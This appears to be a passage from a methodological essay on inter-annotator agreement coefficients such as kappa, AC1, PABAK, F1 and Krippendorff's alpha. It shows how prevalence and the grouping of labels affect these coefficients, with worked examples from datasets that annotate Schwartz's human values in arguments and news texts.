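Gwet's coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For a yes/no question, this term is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" answers. That is one minus the chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa. Gwet assumes that annotators guess only on some texts and treats a lopsided split of answers as a sign that they rarely guessed. As a value becomes rarer, chance agreement rises towards one in kappa and falls towards zero in AC1. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, note that Gwet's chance term can never exceed 0.5.

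PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 whatever the data. The formula then simplifies to 2*Po* − 1, where *Po* is observed agreement, so PABAK is just *Po* on a different scale. It suits a researcher who wants to know how much more annotators agreed than they would have by tossing a coin for every answer.

The coefficients are nearly the same when a value is fairly common. In the four-text example, annotators marked security 5 times out of 12, and kappa is 0.657, AC1 is 0.676 and PABAK is 0.667. The coefficients differ much more in Menzner and Leidner's example of four news sentences and 31 types of bias, because only 7.5% of all decisions were "yes". The pooled kappa there is 0.232, but AC1 is 0.903 and PABAK is 0.828.

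Menzner and Leidner also calculated the lowest possible value of each coefficient. They kept the number of "yes" decisions for each type and spread them over the sentences so that annotators disagreed as much as possible. The pooled kappa would then have been −0.344, but PABAK would still have been 0.699 and AC1 0.830. An AC1 of 0.903 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. On all three coefficients, the real annotators were 43% of the way from the worst possible result to perfect agreement, and the figures differ only because the zero point of each coefficient is different.

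AC1 and PABAK also depend on how many unused labels are on the list. Removing the 20 types of bias that nobody chose leaves the pooled kappa unchanged but lowers AC1 to 0.646 and PABAK to 0.515. An unused label counts as perfect agreement under these two coefficients, so a project could raise its AC1 just by adding values that never occur in its texts.

To see what scores guessing would produce, Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who answered at random. When these annotators said yes 20% of the time, the pooled kappa averaged −0.007, PABAK 0.359 and AC1 0.529. The formulas give almost the same values and can also be used to calculate scores for rarer labels.

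| Expected score of annotators who guess | Yes 50% of the time | Yes 20% | Yes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

Many human values are much rarer than 20%. "Be neat and tidy" has a rate of 0.2% in the American arguments of Kiesel and colleagues, and annotators who guessed at that rate would have an AC1 of 0.996.

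In another of the simulations, each annotator got 10% of the answers wrong. When the true rate of "yes" was 20% instead of 50%, PABAK stayed at about 0.64, the pooled kappa fell from 0.634 to 0.523, and AC1 rose from 0.647 to 0.710. This does not clearly favour PABAK or AC1 over kappa, because the annotators' "yes" marks were less trustworthy when the label was rarer, even though the annotators were equally careful in both cases. At a true rate of 50%, 90% of those marks were correct, but at 20% only 69% were, because there were more texts on which an annotator could wrongly say yes.

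Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa, which helps in small studies. But a stable coefficient is of little use if annotators who guess would also score high on it. AC1 and PABAK are poor main measures for a project that needs annotators to recognise rare values, though reporting them alongside kappa does no harm.

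### When one annotator marks a value, does another?

For one value and two annotators, pairwise F1 is twice the number of texts both marked with that value, divided by the total number of such marks the two made. Texts that neither marked have no effect on it. F1 is better known as a measure of classifier accuracy, and here researchers treat one annotator's labels as predictions of the other's.

F1 has no correction for chance. Two annotators who mark a value at random at rate *p* will have an F1 of about *p*, which is negligible for a rare value but 0.8 for one that they mark 80% of the time. A little algebra shows that correcting F1 for this gives the label-wise Fleiss' kappa of the two annotators:

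κ = (F1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

The same holds for more annotators if the marks are added up over all pairs. For a rare value, *p* is close to zero, and kappa and F1 are nearly equal. If annotators rarely mark the same texts, both will be low, so a low kappa on a rare value can't be dismissed as a side effect of the texts that nobody marked.

The formula also helps interpret the Value Kaleidoscope figures. In the same evaluation of six systems, annotators also judged whether each system's explanations were good and whether it had correctly labelled each item as supporting or opposing the action. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures, assuming all three judgments were yes/no questions.

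| Judgment | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Share of the rarer answer | F1 on the rarer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.903 | 0.073 | 6% | 0.12 |
| Explanation quality | 0.842 | 0.180 | 11% | 0.27 |
| Support or opposition | 0.860 | 0.345 | 12% | 0.42 |

When one annotator judged an item irrelevant, a second annotator agreed only about 12% of the time. When the choice was between support and opposition, agreement on the rarer answer was over three times as high, even though observed agreement was lower than for relevance.

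Missing answers can distort F1 as much as they distort kappa. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three annotators label emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One annotator labelled only 184 sentences and left most of the others blank. When the researchers counted the blanks as "no", this annotator's F1 with one of the others, averaged over eight emotions, was 0.08. On only the sentences this annotator had labelled, it was 0.39. On those sentences, F1 between the other two annotators, who had labelled most of the book, also rose, from 0.38 to 0.49. Missing answers therefore probably don't explain all of the first annotator's increase, and the emotions in those sentences may have been clearer.

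Correcting for chance is harder when researchers measure overlap between whole sets of labels. Suppose there are ten equally common values, and two annotators count as agreeing if they share at least one. Annotators who pick one value each at random will agree 10% of the time, but those who pick three each will agree 71% of the time. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-label Annotations*, therefore estimate chance agreement by simulation. A program draws annotations at random many times, calculates the chosen measure each time, and uses the average as the chance term. This makes it easier to compare datasets whose annotators differ in how often they choose two labels.

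On the four news sentences, Menzner and Leidner calculated a bootstrapped F1 of 0.366, compared with a pooled kappa of 0.232. In their simulations, bootstrapped F1 stayed close to zero at every prevalence when annotators guessed, so it avoids the main weakness of AC1. They object that its simulated chance term is harder to interpret than a formula, and that it ignores joint omissions, which can show that both annotators considered a label and rejected it. The second objection is weak when annotators only scan a long list of labels.

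### Verbal scales and thresholds

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words using a scale that the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a useful guideline but acknowledged that it was arbitrary.

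The scale was meant for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using it for AC1. A researcher who ignored the warning could describe the same annotations of Menzner and Leidner's four sentences as "fair" based on the pooled kappa or "almost perfect" based on AC1.

Krippendorff's thresholds come from content analysis, in which researchers draw conclusions about a body of texts from coded variables. His textbook advises them to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. He did not derive these numbers mathematically, and he wrote that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

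Both sets of cut-offs are hard to apply to rare values. If two annotators each get only 1% of their answers wrong, their kappa is 0.96 for a value that half the texts express, 0.49 for a value in 1% of the texts, and 0.16 for one in 0.2% of them. Calling the last figure "slight agreement" would be misleading about how carefully they worked but fair about the labels themselves, because wrong "yes" labels would outnumber correct ones by about five to one. Readers can't tell from a verbal scale whether a low figure reflects careless annotators or a rare value, and the remedies differ. More training might help careless annotators, while careful annotators of a very rare value may need a second person to check every "yes".

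Because common values dominate the pooled kappa, a dataset could also pass the 0.80 threshold even if its annotators hardly ever agree on a less common value such as humility. James reports a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace fixed thresholds with replication, in which a second group repeats the annotation and researchers compare the results. This seems a better test for value labels because it sets a standard for the particular task, but it takes much more work than applying a fixed threshold.

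### What to report

Researchers should fix the list of values before annotation begins and state whether annotators had to consider every value for every text. Menzner and Leidner warn against removing unused labels afterwards just to improve the result. They also advise choosing the main model of chance agreement in advance, since a researcher who calculates several coefficients first can pick the highest.

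The most useful figures are each value's prevalence and observed agreement, because with complete yes/no data a reader can use them to calculate kappa, AC1, PABAK and F1 (pooled over annotator pairs). Jaccard and MASI are calculated from the full sets of labels, so researchers who use them should also publish each annotator's choices and their rule for empty sets. James cites a review of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues, who found that many papers report kappa without accounting for class imbalance or sample size.

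Every coefficient also needs a confidence interval. Menzner and Leidner suggest computing one with a bootstrap that preserves the structure of the study. Researchers recalculate the coefficient on many resampled datasets and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They have to resample whole texts, with every annotator's labels attached, because resampling single labels would separate the labels that the coefficient compares.

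Such an interval can be very wide for a rare value even when the dataset is large. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 texts, both mark humility on three of them, and only one marks it on another three. Kappa is 0.67. But about 5% of bootstrap samples contain none of the three texts that both annotators marked, and about 5% contain none of the three that only one marked. The 95% interval therefore runs from about zero to one. To narrow it, the researchers would need more texts that express humility. They could search for likely examples, but this would change the prevalence, so they would have to report kappa for those texts separately from kappa for a random sample.

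## What does grouping values into broader categories do to the coefficient?

When a specific value is too rare to give a stable kappa, researchers can group it with related values and study the broader category. The simplest method is roll-up, which gives a text the broad label if it has any of the specific labels in that category. Kiesel and colleagues rolled up their final labels, so an argument labelled "have good health" automatically received "security: personal", "conservation" and the broader labels above them. Roll-up can raise or lower kappa substantially, even though no annotator changes an answer.

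To see why, it helps to write the kappa of a single label in terms of disagreement:

κ = 1 − *D* / 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *D* is the share of annotator pairs that gave different answers, and 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the disagreement expected by chance at prevalence *p*. The formula is the same label-wise kappa, rearranged. Grouping values affects *D* because annotators who chose different values from the same group now count as agreeing. It also affects *p*, and therefore the disagreement expected by chance, because a broad label applies to at least as many texts as any of its members.

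### Mixed-up values and missed values

Suppose annotators X and Y read ten texts and look for two values, personal security and societal security. On each of the first four texts, one annotator sees personal security and the other sees societal security.

| Mix-up example | Texts 1–4 | Text 5 | Text 6 | Texts 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X marks | personal | personal | societal | nothing |
| Y marks | societal | personal | societal | nothing |

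X marks personal security five times and Y marks it once, so its prevalence is 6/20, or 0.3, and the expected disagreement is 0.42. The annotators disagree on four of the ten texts, so kappa is 1 − 0.40/0.42, or 0.05. Societal security has the same kappa. After roll-up, both annotators have marked security on texts 1 to 6 and neither has marked it on the others, so kappa for the group is 1.00. The annotators agree completely on which texts express security but agree little on which kind.

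In another set of ten texts, X and Y never confuse the two kinds of security, but each misses a value that the other marks.

| Missed-value example | Texts 1–4 | Text 5 | Text 6 | Texts 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X marks | personal, societal | personal | nothing | nothing |
| Y marks | personal, societal | nothing | societal | nothing |

For each value, the annotators disagree on only one text, the prevalence is 0.45, and kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.495, or 0.80. Roll-up lowers kappa to 0.60. Chance agreement hardly changes, because the prevalence of the group is 0.50. Kappa falls because the annotators disagree about the group on two texts, 5 and 6, instead of one. Their agreement on the first four texts also counts for less, because roll-up reduces the "yes" answers they agreed on there from eight, two per text, to four.

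Two annotators disagree about a group when one has marked at least one of its values and the other has marked none. Each such disagreement requires at least one disagreement about a specific value, so *D* for the group can't exceed the sum of *D* over its members. It can be as low as zero, as in the mix-up example, or equal to the sum, as in the missed-value example. Researchers can see where their own data fall in this range by counting how many disagreements about specific values occur when both annotators have marked something in the same group. All eight do in the mix-up example, and neither of the two does in the missed-value example.

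Grouping can also add disagreements when a value belongs to two groups. In the taxonomy of Kiesel and colleagues, "have pleasure" counts towards both openness to change and self-enhancement. If one annotator marks only "have pleasure" and another marks nothing, they disagree once on the individual values but twice on the four higher-order groups.

Grouping values can't raise the expected kappa above zero at any level if two annotators mark specific values at random, without regard to the text, because their broad labels are then random too. A high kappa for a group is therefore evidence that annotators recognise something the group's values have in common, but it doesn't show that they can tell those values apart.

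### How prevalence moves chance agreement

The prevalence of a category lies between that of its most common value and the sum over all its values. In the American arguments of Kiesel and colleagues, the five values under personal security range from 0.2% ("be neat and tidy") to 19.9% ("have a comfortable life") and add up to 45.6%. The prevalence of personal security is therefore between 19.9% and 45.6%, depending on how often its values occur together. Hedonism contains only "have pleasure", at 3.9%, so grouping changes neither its prevalence nor its kappa. How much a category gains in prevalence thus depends partly on how many values the researchers listed under it.

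Expected disagreement, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is highest when *p* is one half. Grouping rare values therefore makes a given amount of disagreement smaller relative to chance until the group applies to about half the texts. Further grouping has the opposite effect, because "no" becomes the rarer answer.

The test set of American arguments shows how large this effect can be. Kiesel and colleagues included a baseline classifier that assigns every label to every argument. Its precision for each label equals that label's frequency, so its average precision at each level is the mean label frequency. The other columns of the table, calculated from that mean, give the chance agreement, the kappa that would result from 90% raw agreement, and the raw agreement needed for a kappa of 0.60.

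| Level | Mean label frequency | Chance agreement | Kappa at 90% agreement | Agreement needed for kappa 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 values | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 94% |
| 20 categories | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 88% |
| 4 higher-order groups | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 81% |
| 2 halves, by focus | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 90% |
| 2 halves, by motive | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 94% |

With raw agreement fixed at 90%, kappa more than doubles from the 54 values to the four higher-order groups, then falls back to its original level for the two halves by motive, growth and self-protection. It falls because almost every argument carries both labels. Kiesel and colleagues remark that these dichotomies mostly don't divide arguments into two separate groups. An annotator who has marked three or four values has usually covered both halves, so kappa depends on the few arguments where one half is absent.

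These figures are approximations, mainly because they treat all labels at a level as equally common. Menzner and Leidner warn that very different sets of frequencies can have the same mean. Any spread around the mean raises average chance agreement, so the table overstates the pooled kappa. For the 54 values the error is small. Kiesel and colleagues publish the frequency of each value in the whole American part of the dataset, where the mean is also 0.08. Calculating chance agreement value by value gives 0.86, which lowers the kappa for 90% raw agreement from 0.32 to 0.29. If two of the four higher-order groups had a frequency of 0.8 and two had 0.4, the mean would still be 0.60, but kappa would be 0.75 instead of 0.79.

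The frequencies also describe final labels, which the researchers obtained by using a statistical model to merge three annotators' answers. Kappa is calculated from the individual answers, and the share of "yes" among those may be somewhat different. Raw agreement won't stay at 90% when values are grouped, as both ten-text examples show. The table isolates the effect of prevalence, so it can't predict what kappa a real project will get. But it shows that a kappa of 0.32 for specific values and one of 0.79 for broad groups can correspond to the same rate of disagreement per question.

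### Merging when annotators choose only one value

If each annotator must choose exactly one value per text, merging two values can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. Raw agreement therefore can't fall, so kappa falls only if chance agreement rises enough to outweigh any gain in raw agreement. Warrens (2010) proves in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* that, apart from trivial cases, any set of three or more categories has a pair whose merger raises kappa and another whose merger lowers it.

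He illustrates this with data from Jacob Cohen's 1960 paper, in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. The last column of the table shows a coefficient called S, calculated here from the same data. S sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. With two categories, S is the same as PABAK.

| Descriptions merged | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | S |
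|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Merging descriptions 1 and 2 raises raw agreement the most, but it lowers kappa because one category then holds about 85% of the choices. Two parents choosing at random at the new rates would agree 74% of the time.

The proof depends on a condition found by the statistician Hubert Schouten. Merging two categories raises kappa if the ratio between how often annotators confuse them and how often they would by chance is higher than the same ratio for all disagreements together. Parents confused descriptions 2 and 3 in 8% of families, against 9% expected by chance, a ratio of 0.89. For descriptions 1 and 2, the figures are 12% and 33%, a ratio of 0.36. The ratio for all disagreements is 0.51. This overall ratio is an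 average over the pairs, so unless all pairs have the same ratio, at least one must be above it and another below it.

Merging categories can also raise or lower kappa for larger groups of annotators. Warrens (2012), in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*, uses the judgments of three pathologists who sorted 118 tissue slides into five categories, from negative to invasive cancer. Kappa was 0.413 with all five categories. It rose to 0.573 when "negative" was merged with abnormal cell growth, and cancer that had not spread into surrounding tissue was merged with cancer that had just begun to. It fell to 0.367 when abnormal growth was merged with invasive cancer, and "negative" with early invasive cancer. A doctor would not want the second grouping. The first is more natural, but it no longer shows whether a cancer has started to invade, which may be what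 the patient most needs to know.

Coefficients with a fixed baseline have the same problem. According to *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012), there is always at least one way of merging categories that increases S, too. In the parents' data, every merger increases S, and the largest increase comes from the merger that lowers kappa most.

With single-choice data, a researcher who picks mergers by their effect on kappa can therefore always report an improvement. Warrens cautions that the merged scale may be more reliable but lack face validity, meaning that it no longer looks like a sensible measure of the subject. A better use of the condition is to find the categories that annotators confuse most and improve their definitions. When reporting agreement on broad values, fixing the groups in advance is safer, for instance by taking them from Schwartz's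 theory.

The theorem doesn't carry over to annotation with several values per text, where grouping may not raise the coefficient at all. Suppose the missed-value example had a third value, which both annotators also mark on texts 1 to 4 and only one marks on text 7. Each of the three possible mergers would then lower the pooled kappa from 0.80 to 0.70.

### Asking about groups directly

Researchers can also ask annotators a separate question about each group, such as whether the text expresses security of any kind, instead of rolling up the specific labels. Agreement on the broad question can't be calculated from the specific labels, because annotators may not answer it as those labels imply. In the missed-value example, Y marked neither kind of security on text 5 but might still have said that the text was about security in general. If Y had done so, and X had done the same on text 6, kappa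 for the group would have been 1.00 instead of 0.60. Annotators may also contradict themselves, for instance by marking societal security but answering no to the question about security. Roll-up rules out such contradictions, but annotators then can't record a broad value that fits none of the specific descriptions.

In a top-down design, such as the one Epstein and colleagues used, annotators who say no to the security group never see the questions about the two kinds of security. If the researcher records those unasked questions as "no", kappa will include agreement on questions the annotators never answered.

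The hierarchical kappa of Moons and Vandervieren counts, for each specific value, only the decisions that annotators had the opportunity to make. Observed agreement covers pairs of annotators who both reached the question, and prevalence is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of times an annotator could have said yes. The overall coefficient is

κ = Σ *w*φ(*Po* − *Pe*) / Σ *w*φ(1 − *Pe*)

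where *w* is again the importance the researcher gives to each label. The new factor, φ, is the number of opportunities to choose the label as a share of all texts times annotators. It equals one for every top-level group.

Suppose X and Y had given the answers in the mix-up example in a top-down design, with security as the group. Both chose security on texts 1 to 6, so each specific value had 12 opportunities out of 20, and φ is 0.6. The annotators agree about personal security on only two of those six texts, 5 and 6, so observed agreement is 1/3. With six "yes" answers in 12 opportunities, prevalence and chance agreement are both 0.5. Kappa is therefore (1/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2), or −0.33, for personal security, and societal security has the same kappa.

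| Label | φ | *Po* − *Pe* | 1 − *Pe* | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (group) | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Personal security | 0.6 | −0.17 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Societal security | 0.6 | −0.17 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

If all three labels count equally, the overall kappa is (0.48 − 0.10 − 0.10) / (0.48 + 0.30 + 0.30), or 0.26. Ignoring the hierarchy and treating the blanks on texts 7 to 10 as "no" would give 0.05 for each kind of security and 0.39 overall. The lower figures are right for this design, since neither annotator considered the two kinds on those four texts. The hierarchical kappa of −0.33 for each kind measures how well annotators tell the two kinds apart once both have seen security, while the flat kappa of 0.05 also counts their agreement that security is absent.

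In the missed-value example, the hierarchical kappa is 0.60 for security, 1.00 for each specific value and 0.71 overall. All the disagreement it measures is about the group, because no two annotators both reached the specific questions on text 5 or text 6. So in a top-down design, researchers should publish the coefficients for groups and specific values separately. Readers can't tell from an overall 0.26 or 0.71 at which step the annotators diverged, and so whether the definition of the group or the definitions of its members need work.

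Moons and Vandervieren introduced φ because a question that annotators rarely reach would otherwise count too much. In their hypothetical example, only two annotators could choose a subcategory, for only one subject, and they disagreed. Without φ, this disagreement would subtract 0.5 from the numerator of the overall kappa and add 0.5 to the denominator, as if every annotator could have chosen the subcategory for every subject. φ reduces this effect to almost nothing.

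A single answer can still change the specific coefficients substantially. When only one annotator reaches a question, there is no second answer to pair with theirs, but their answer still counts towards prevalence. In the mathematics exam that Moons and Vandervieren analyse, one feedback item has a kappa of −0.235. One of its ticks came from a teacher who was the only one to reach the item for that student, and leaving out that tick would change kappa to −0.125.

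### Partial credit for near misses

Researchers can keep related values separate instead of merging them, and count a confusion between them as a smaller disagreement. *Measuring annotator agreement in a complex hierarchical dialogue act annotation scheme* (Geertzen and Bunt, 2006) did this for labels that describe what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a yes/no question. Some of the labels are more specific versions of others. A "check", for instance, is a yes/no question whose speaker already suspects the answer. If one annotator chose the general label and another the specific one, they received a credit of 0.75 when the labels were one level apart and 0.75², or 0.56, when they were two levels apart.

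With the same annotations, this raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.71 for labels about the task of the conversation, and from 0.21 to 0.57 for labels about a speaker's feedback on earlier utterances. The first increase passed the threshold of 0.67 that Geertzen and Bunt used. They justify the number 0.75 only by calling it "plausible". Their rule also gives credit only when one label is an ancestor of the other. Personal and societal security are siblings, so confusing them, as in the mix-up example, would still count as complete disagreement.

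Because Schwartz arranges values in a circle, another possible rule is to give partial credit when annotators choose neighbouring values. Warrens and Pratiwi (2016), in *Kappa Coefficients for Circular Classifications*, study coefficients of this kind for annotators who choose one category per item. In their invented example, two people sort 200 photographs of faces into eight feelings arranged in a circle and disagree only between neighbouring feelings. Kappa is 0.75 with no credit for neighbours, 0.80 with a credit of 0.25, 0.85 with 0.50 and 0.92 with 0.75. It would approach 1 as the credit approached 1.

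Warrens and Pratiwi show that giving credit when annotators choose neighbouring categories raises kappa only if annotators confuse those categories more often, relative to chance, than distant ones. A rise is therefore some evidence that the order of values around the circle matches the mistakes annotators make. The size of the rise depends on how much credit the researcher chose to give, and Warrens and Pratiwi recommend stricter standards for coefficients that tend to produce higher values.

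They also prove that partial credit for near misses is closely related to merging categories. With ten categories in a circle, a credit of 0.1 gives exactly a weighted average of the ten kappas from merging each pair of neighbours in turn. Partial credit is in effect a mild form of grouping, and full credit for confusing two values is equivalent to merging them.

The mix-up example shows how the coefficient depends on the weight given to confusing the two kinds of security. Suppose a disagreement between either kind of security and no security label has weight 1, and one between "personal" and "societal" has weight *c*. Only the second kind of disagreement occurs, on four of the ten texts. If annotations were paired at random, the first kind would occur 48% of the time and the second 18% of the time. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 0.4*c* / (0.48 + 0.18*c*).

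| Cost of confusing the two kinds of security | Coefficient | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | Pooled kappa for the two specific values |
| 1 | 0.39 | Pooled kappa with the group added as a third label |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | Half credit |
| 0 | 1.00 | Roll-up |

Even the ordinary pooled kappa weights these errors differently, since it counts a confusion as two disagreements and a missed value as one. Adding the broad label "security" makes each count as two, because an annotator who marks nothing now also disagrees about security. Researchers who pool specific and broad labels into one figure have therefore chosen a distance between values, perhaps without noticing.

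How heavily to penalize confusing the two kinds of security depends on what the labels are for, so it can't be determined from the taxonomy or the data alone. If a developer wants to find texts about any kind of security, the confusion does no harm. But researchers studying attitudes to immigration would have no reason to give partial credit for it, however close the two kinds are on the circle, because the surveys behind Schwartz's split showed that the difference matters for those attitudes. Researchers who do give partial credit should set the amount before annotation and also publish the coefficient without it, so that readers can see how much of the agreement comes from the annotators and how much from the chosen weight.

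## How well do annotators agree when they label Schwartz's values?

Two large projects that label Schwartz's values report almost the same agreement. Kiesel and colleagues had crowd workers judge 54 values and report an alpha of 0.49. Scharfbillig and colleagues had experts choose among 19 values and report an alpha of 0.486. The similarity is largely a coincidence, so it isn't evidence that expertise and the length of the list make no difference. The crowd workers answered every question about every text, whereas the experts' alpha covers only passages that two experts had both marked.

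### Fifty-four questions about each argument

Kiesel and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States through the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk. They started each worker on three trial tasks, rejected about 5% of the work because people had ignored the instructions, and then chose 27 workers to label most of the arguments. Workers spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per question, including the time to read the argument. Each worker saw the values in a random order, which then stayed the same so that the worker could learn it.

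The reported alpha of 0.49 is the plain mean of 54 alphas, one for each value. Alpha here is practically identical to label-wise kappa. Because the mean is unweighted, "be neat and tidy" counts as much as "be just", even though "be just" is over 100 times as common in the American arguments. The mean doesn't show whether annotators agreed about equally on all the values, or very well on some and hardly at all on others.

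The values have an average frequency of about 8%. At that frequency, an alpha of 0.49 implies that two annotators gave the same answer about 92% of the time, but when one said yes, the other also said yes only about 53% of the time. These figures are rough because they treat all values as equally common and use the frequencies of the final labels.

Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of annotating 54 values at once, and they observed that workers sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. They suggest training future annotators on the arguments that caused the most disagreement. Their explanation is plausible, but a worker hurrying through 54 questions may also overlook values. Merging values into broader categories mainly removes confusions between values in the same category. The mean alpha doesn't show how common each kind of error was, so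 it can't be used to predict agreement on broader categories.

The instructions may also have caused some disagreement. They described one to five values as typical and told workers to avoid marking more than ten. If two workers see the same seven values in an argument but each record only five, their labels could have as few as three values in common.

The researchers did not ask annotators about the broader categories. They merged the annotators' answers using MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is, and then gave each argument the broader categories that its labels belong to. One argument in the dataset is that an austerity regime would help to reduce the country's deficit. Its final labels include "have no debts", which belongs to "security: personal", so the argument also received that broader label. Annotators might have rejected "security: personal"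 if asked, since the debts are the country's.

The alpha of 0.49 measures agreement among the individual answers, before MACE merged them and the researchers corrected the labels on 48 arguments that had received more than ten values. It therefore doesn't measure how reproducible the published labels are. Merging three people's answers normally removes some individual errors, but measuring how many would require a second group of workers to label the same arguments.

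### The extended dataset and its 20 categories

*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) extended the collection to 9,324 arguments for a competition in automatic value detection. It added more arguments from the existing American and Indian sources and comments from the Conference on the Future of Europe, an online platform where citizens debated EU policy. Smaller sets came from *New York Times* editorials and the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic religious texts. Thirteen of the original 27 workers returned and answered the same 54 questions about 4,780 new arguments, with three workers per argument.

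Mirzakhmedova and colleagues give no agreement coefficient in the main text. The earlier coefficient of 0.49 may not apply to the new arguments, which make up about half the dataset. For example, the premises (the reasons given for a conclusion) in the European comments average about 40 words, twice as many as in the American arguments, and annotators can find more to disagree about in a longer text.

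The researchers describe one source of confusion. In the religious texts and the editorials, the conclusion often mentions a value. One argument opposes the conclusion "We should secretly give our help to the poor" on the grounds that helping openly encourages others to help. Workers had to identify the value behind this reason, not the value in the conclusion. The researchers checked all 359 arguments from these two sources, along with others on which MACE was close to evenly split, for a total of 727. They corrected labels where necessary, but without a count of the corrections, the check can't replace an agreement coefficient.

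Other researchers have calculated agreement from the workers' individual answers. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) grouped the answers into the 20 broader categories and computed Fleiss' kappa for the eight that workers marked most often, using only the four workers who had labelled the most arguments in common. Their text describes seven of the results in words, and the table lists these descriptions next to the number of specific values in each category.

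| Category | Specific values in it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: dependability | 2 | Substantial |
| Power: resources | 1 | Moderate |
| Security: personal | 5 | Moderate |
| Benevolence: caring | 5 | Moderate |
| Security: societal | 2 | Fair |
| Universalism: concern | 3 | Fair |
| Achievement | 5 | Fair |

On the Landis and Koch scale, these descriptions would cover kappas from just above 0.20 to 0.80. Categories at the same level of the taxonomy can therefore differ greatly in agreement, and the number of values in a category doesn't explain the differences. Achievement and personal security each combine five values but have different grades, as do dependability and societal security, which each combine two. Seven categories and four workers are too few to rule out an effect of breadth, but any effect was too small to stand out from the differences between individual categories.

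Homayounirad and colleagues also label an argument "subjective" for a category if the workers' answers differ. By this measure, achievement is more subjective than universalism, which they suggest is because people share broad ethical principles more widely than personal goals. The kappas give little support to this explanation, since agreement is only fair for both categories. Workers marked "universalism: concern" less often than any of the other seven categories (1,669 times, against 2,948 for achievement), which by itself tends to produce fewer split answers.

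Some disagreements in this dataset would remain however the values were grouped, or nearly so. One argument favours a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One worker linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. Each of these three values belongs to a different higher-order group. Even if the circle is split into just a personal and a social half, universalism falls in the social half and the other two in the personal half.

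### Experts marking passages in nine languages

Scharfbillig and colleagues built ValuesML from 2,354 news articles and 294 excerpts from party manifestos, with 74,231 sentences in all. Sixty-six experts on values, working in nine languages, highlighted any passage that expressed a value, rather than answering a list of yes/no questions about each text. The passages were usually no longer than a sentence. The experts labeled each one with one or more of Schwartz's 19 refined values, and the guidelines encouraged them to pick the dominant value in ambiguous cases. Two experts read 82% of the texts. Only one expert read another 12%, so those texts can't be used to measure agreement.

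The experts received much more training than the crowd workers. They studied a guide, practised on flashcards of increasing difficulty, and all annotated the same speech by Ursula von der Leyen before they started. The leaders of the language teams then met every week to settle difficult cases. After about four months, when the experts had annotated enough texts, the researchers began to calculate agreement and used the results to decide where more training was needed. Even so, alpha stayed fairly stable within each language throughout the campaign. The initial training may well have helped, but the continued discussion seems to have done little to raise agreement further.

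Annotators chose their own passages, so the researchers compared two annotations if their passages shared at least half of their words. This rule gave them about twice as many pairs as requiring identical passages would have, and it changed alpha by only about 0.02. They calculated alpha for the 19 refined values and, from the same annotations, for Schwartz's ten basic values. For the ten, they counted humility as conformity and face as power.

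| Language | Annotators | Alpha, 10 values | Alpha, 19 values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 | 0.016 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 | 0.029 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 | 0.001 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 | 0.024 |
| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 | 0.022 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 | 0.055 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 | 0.038 |
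| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 | 0.027 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 | 0.060 |

Agreement is higher for the ten broader values in every language, though the difference is almost zero in Italian. Merging values can also lower alpha, so the higher agreement suggests that the experts had somewhat more trouble telling apart two kinds of security, or three kinds of universalism, than telling security from universalism.

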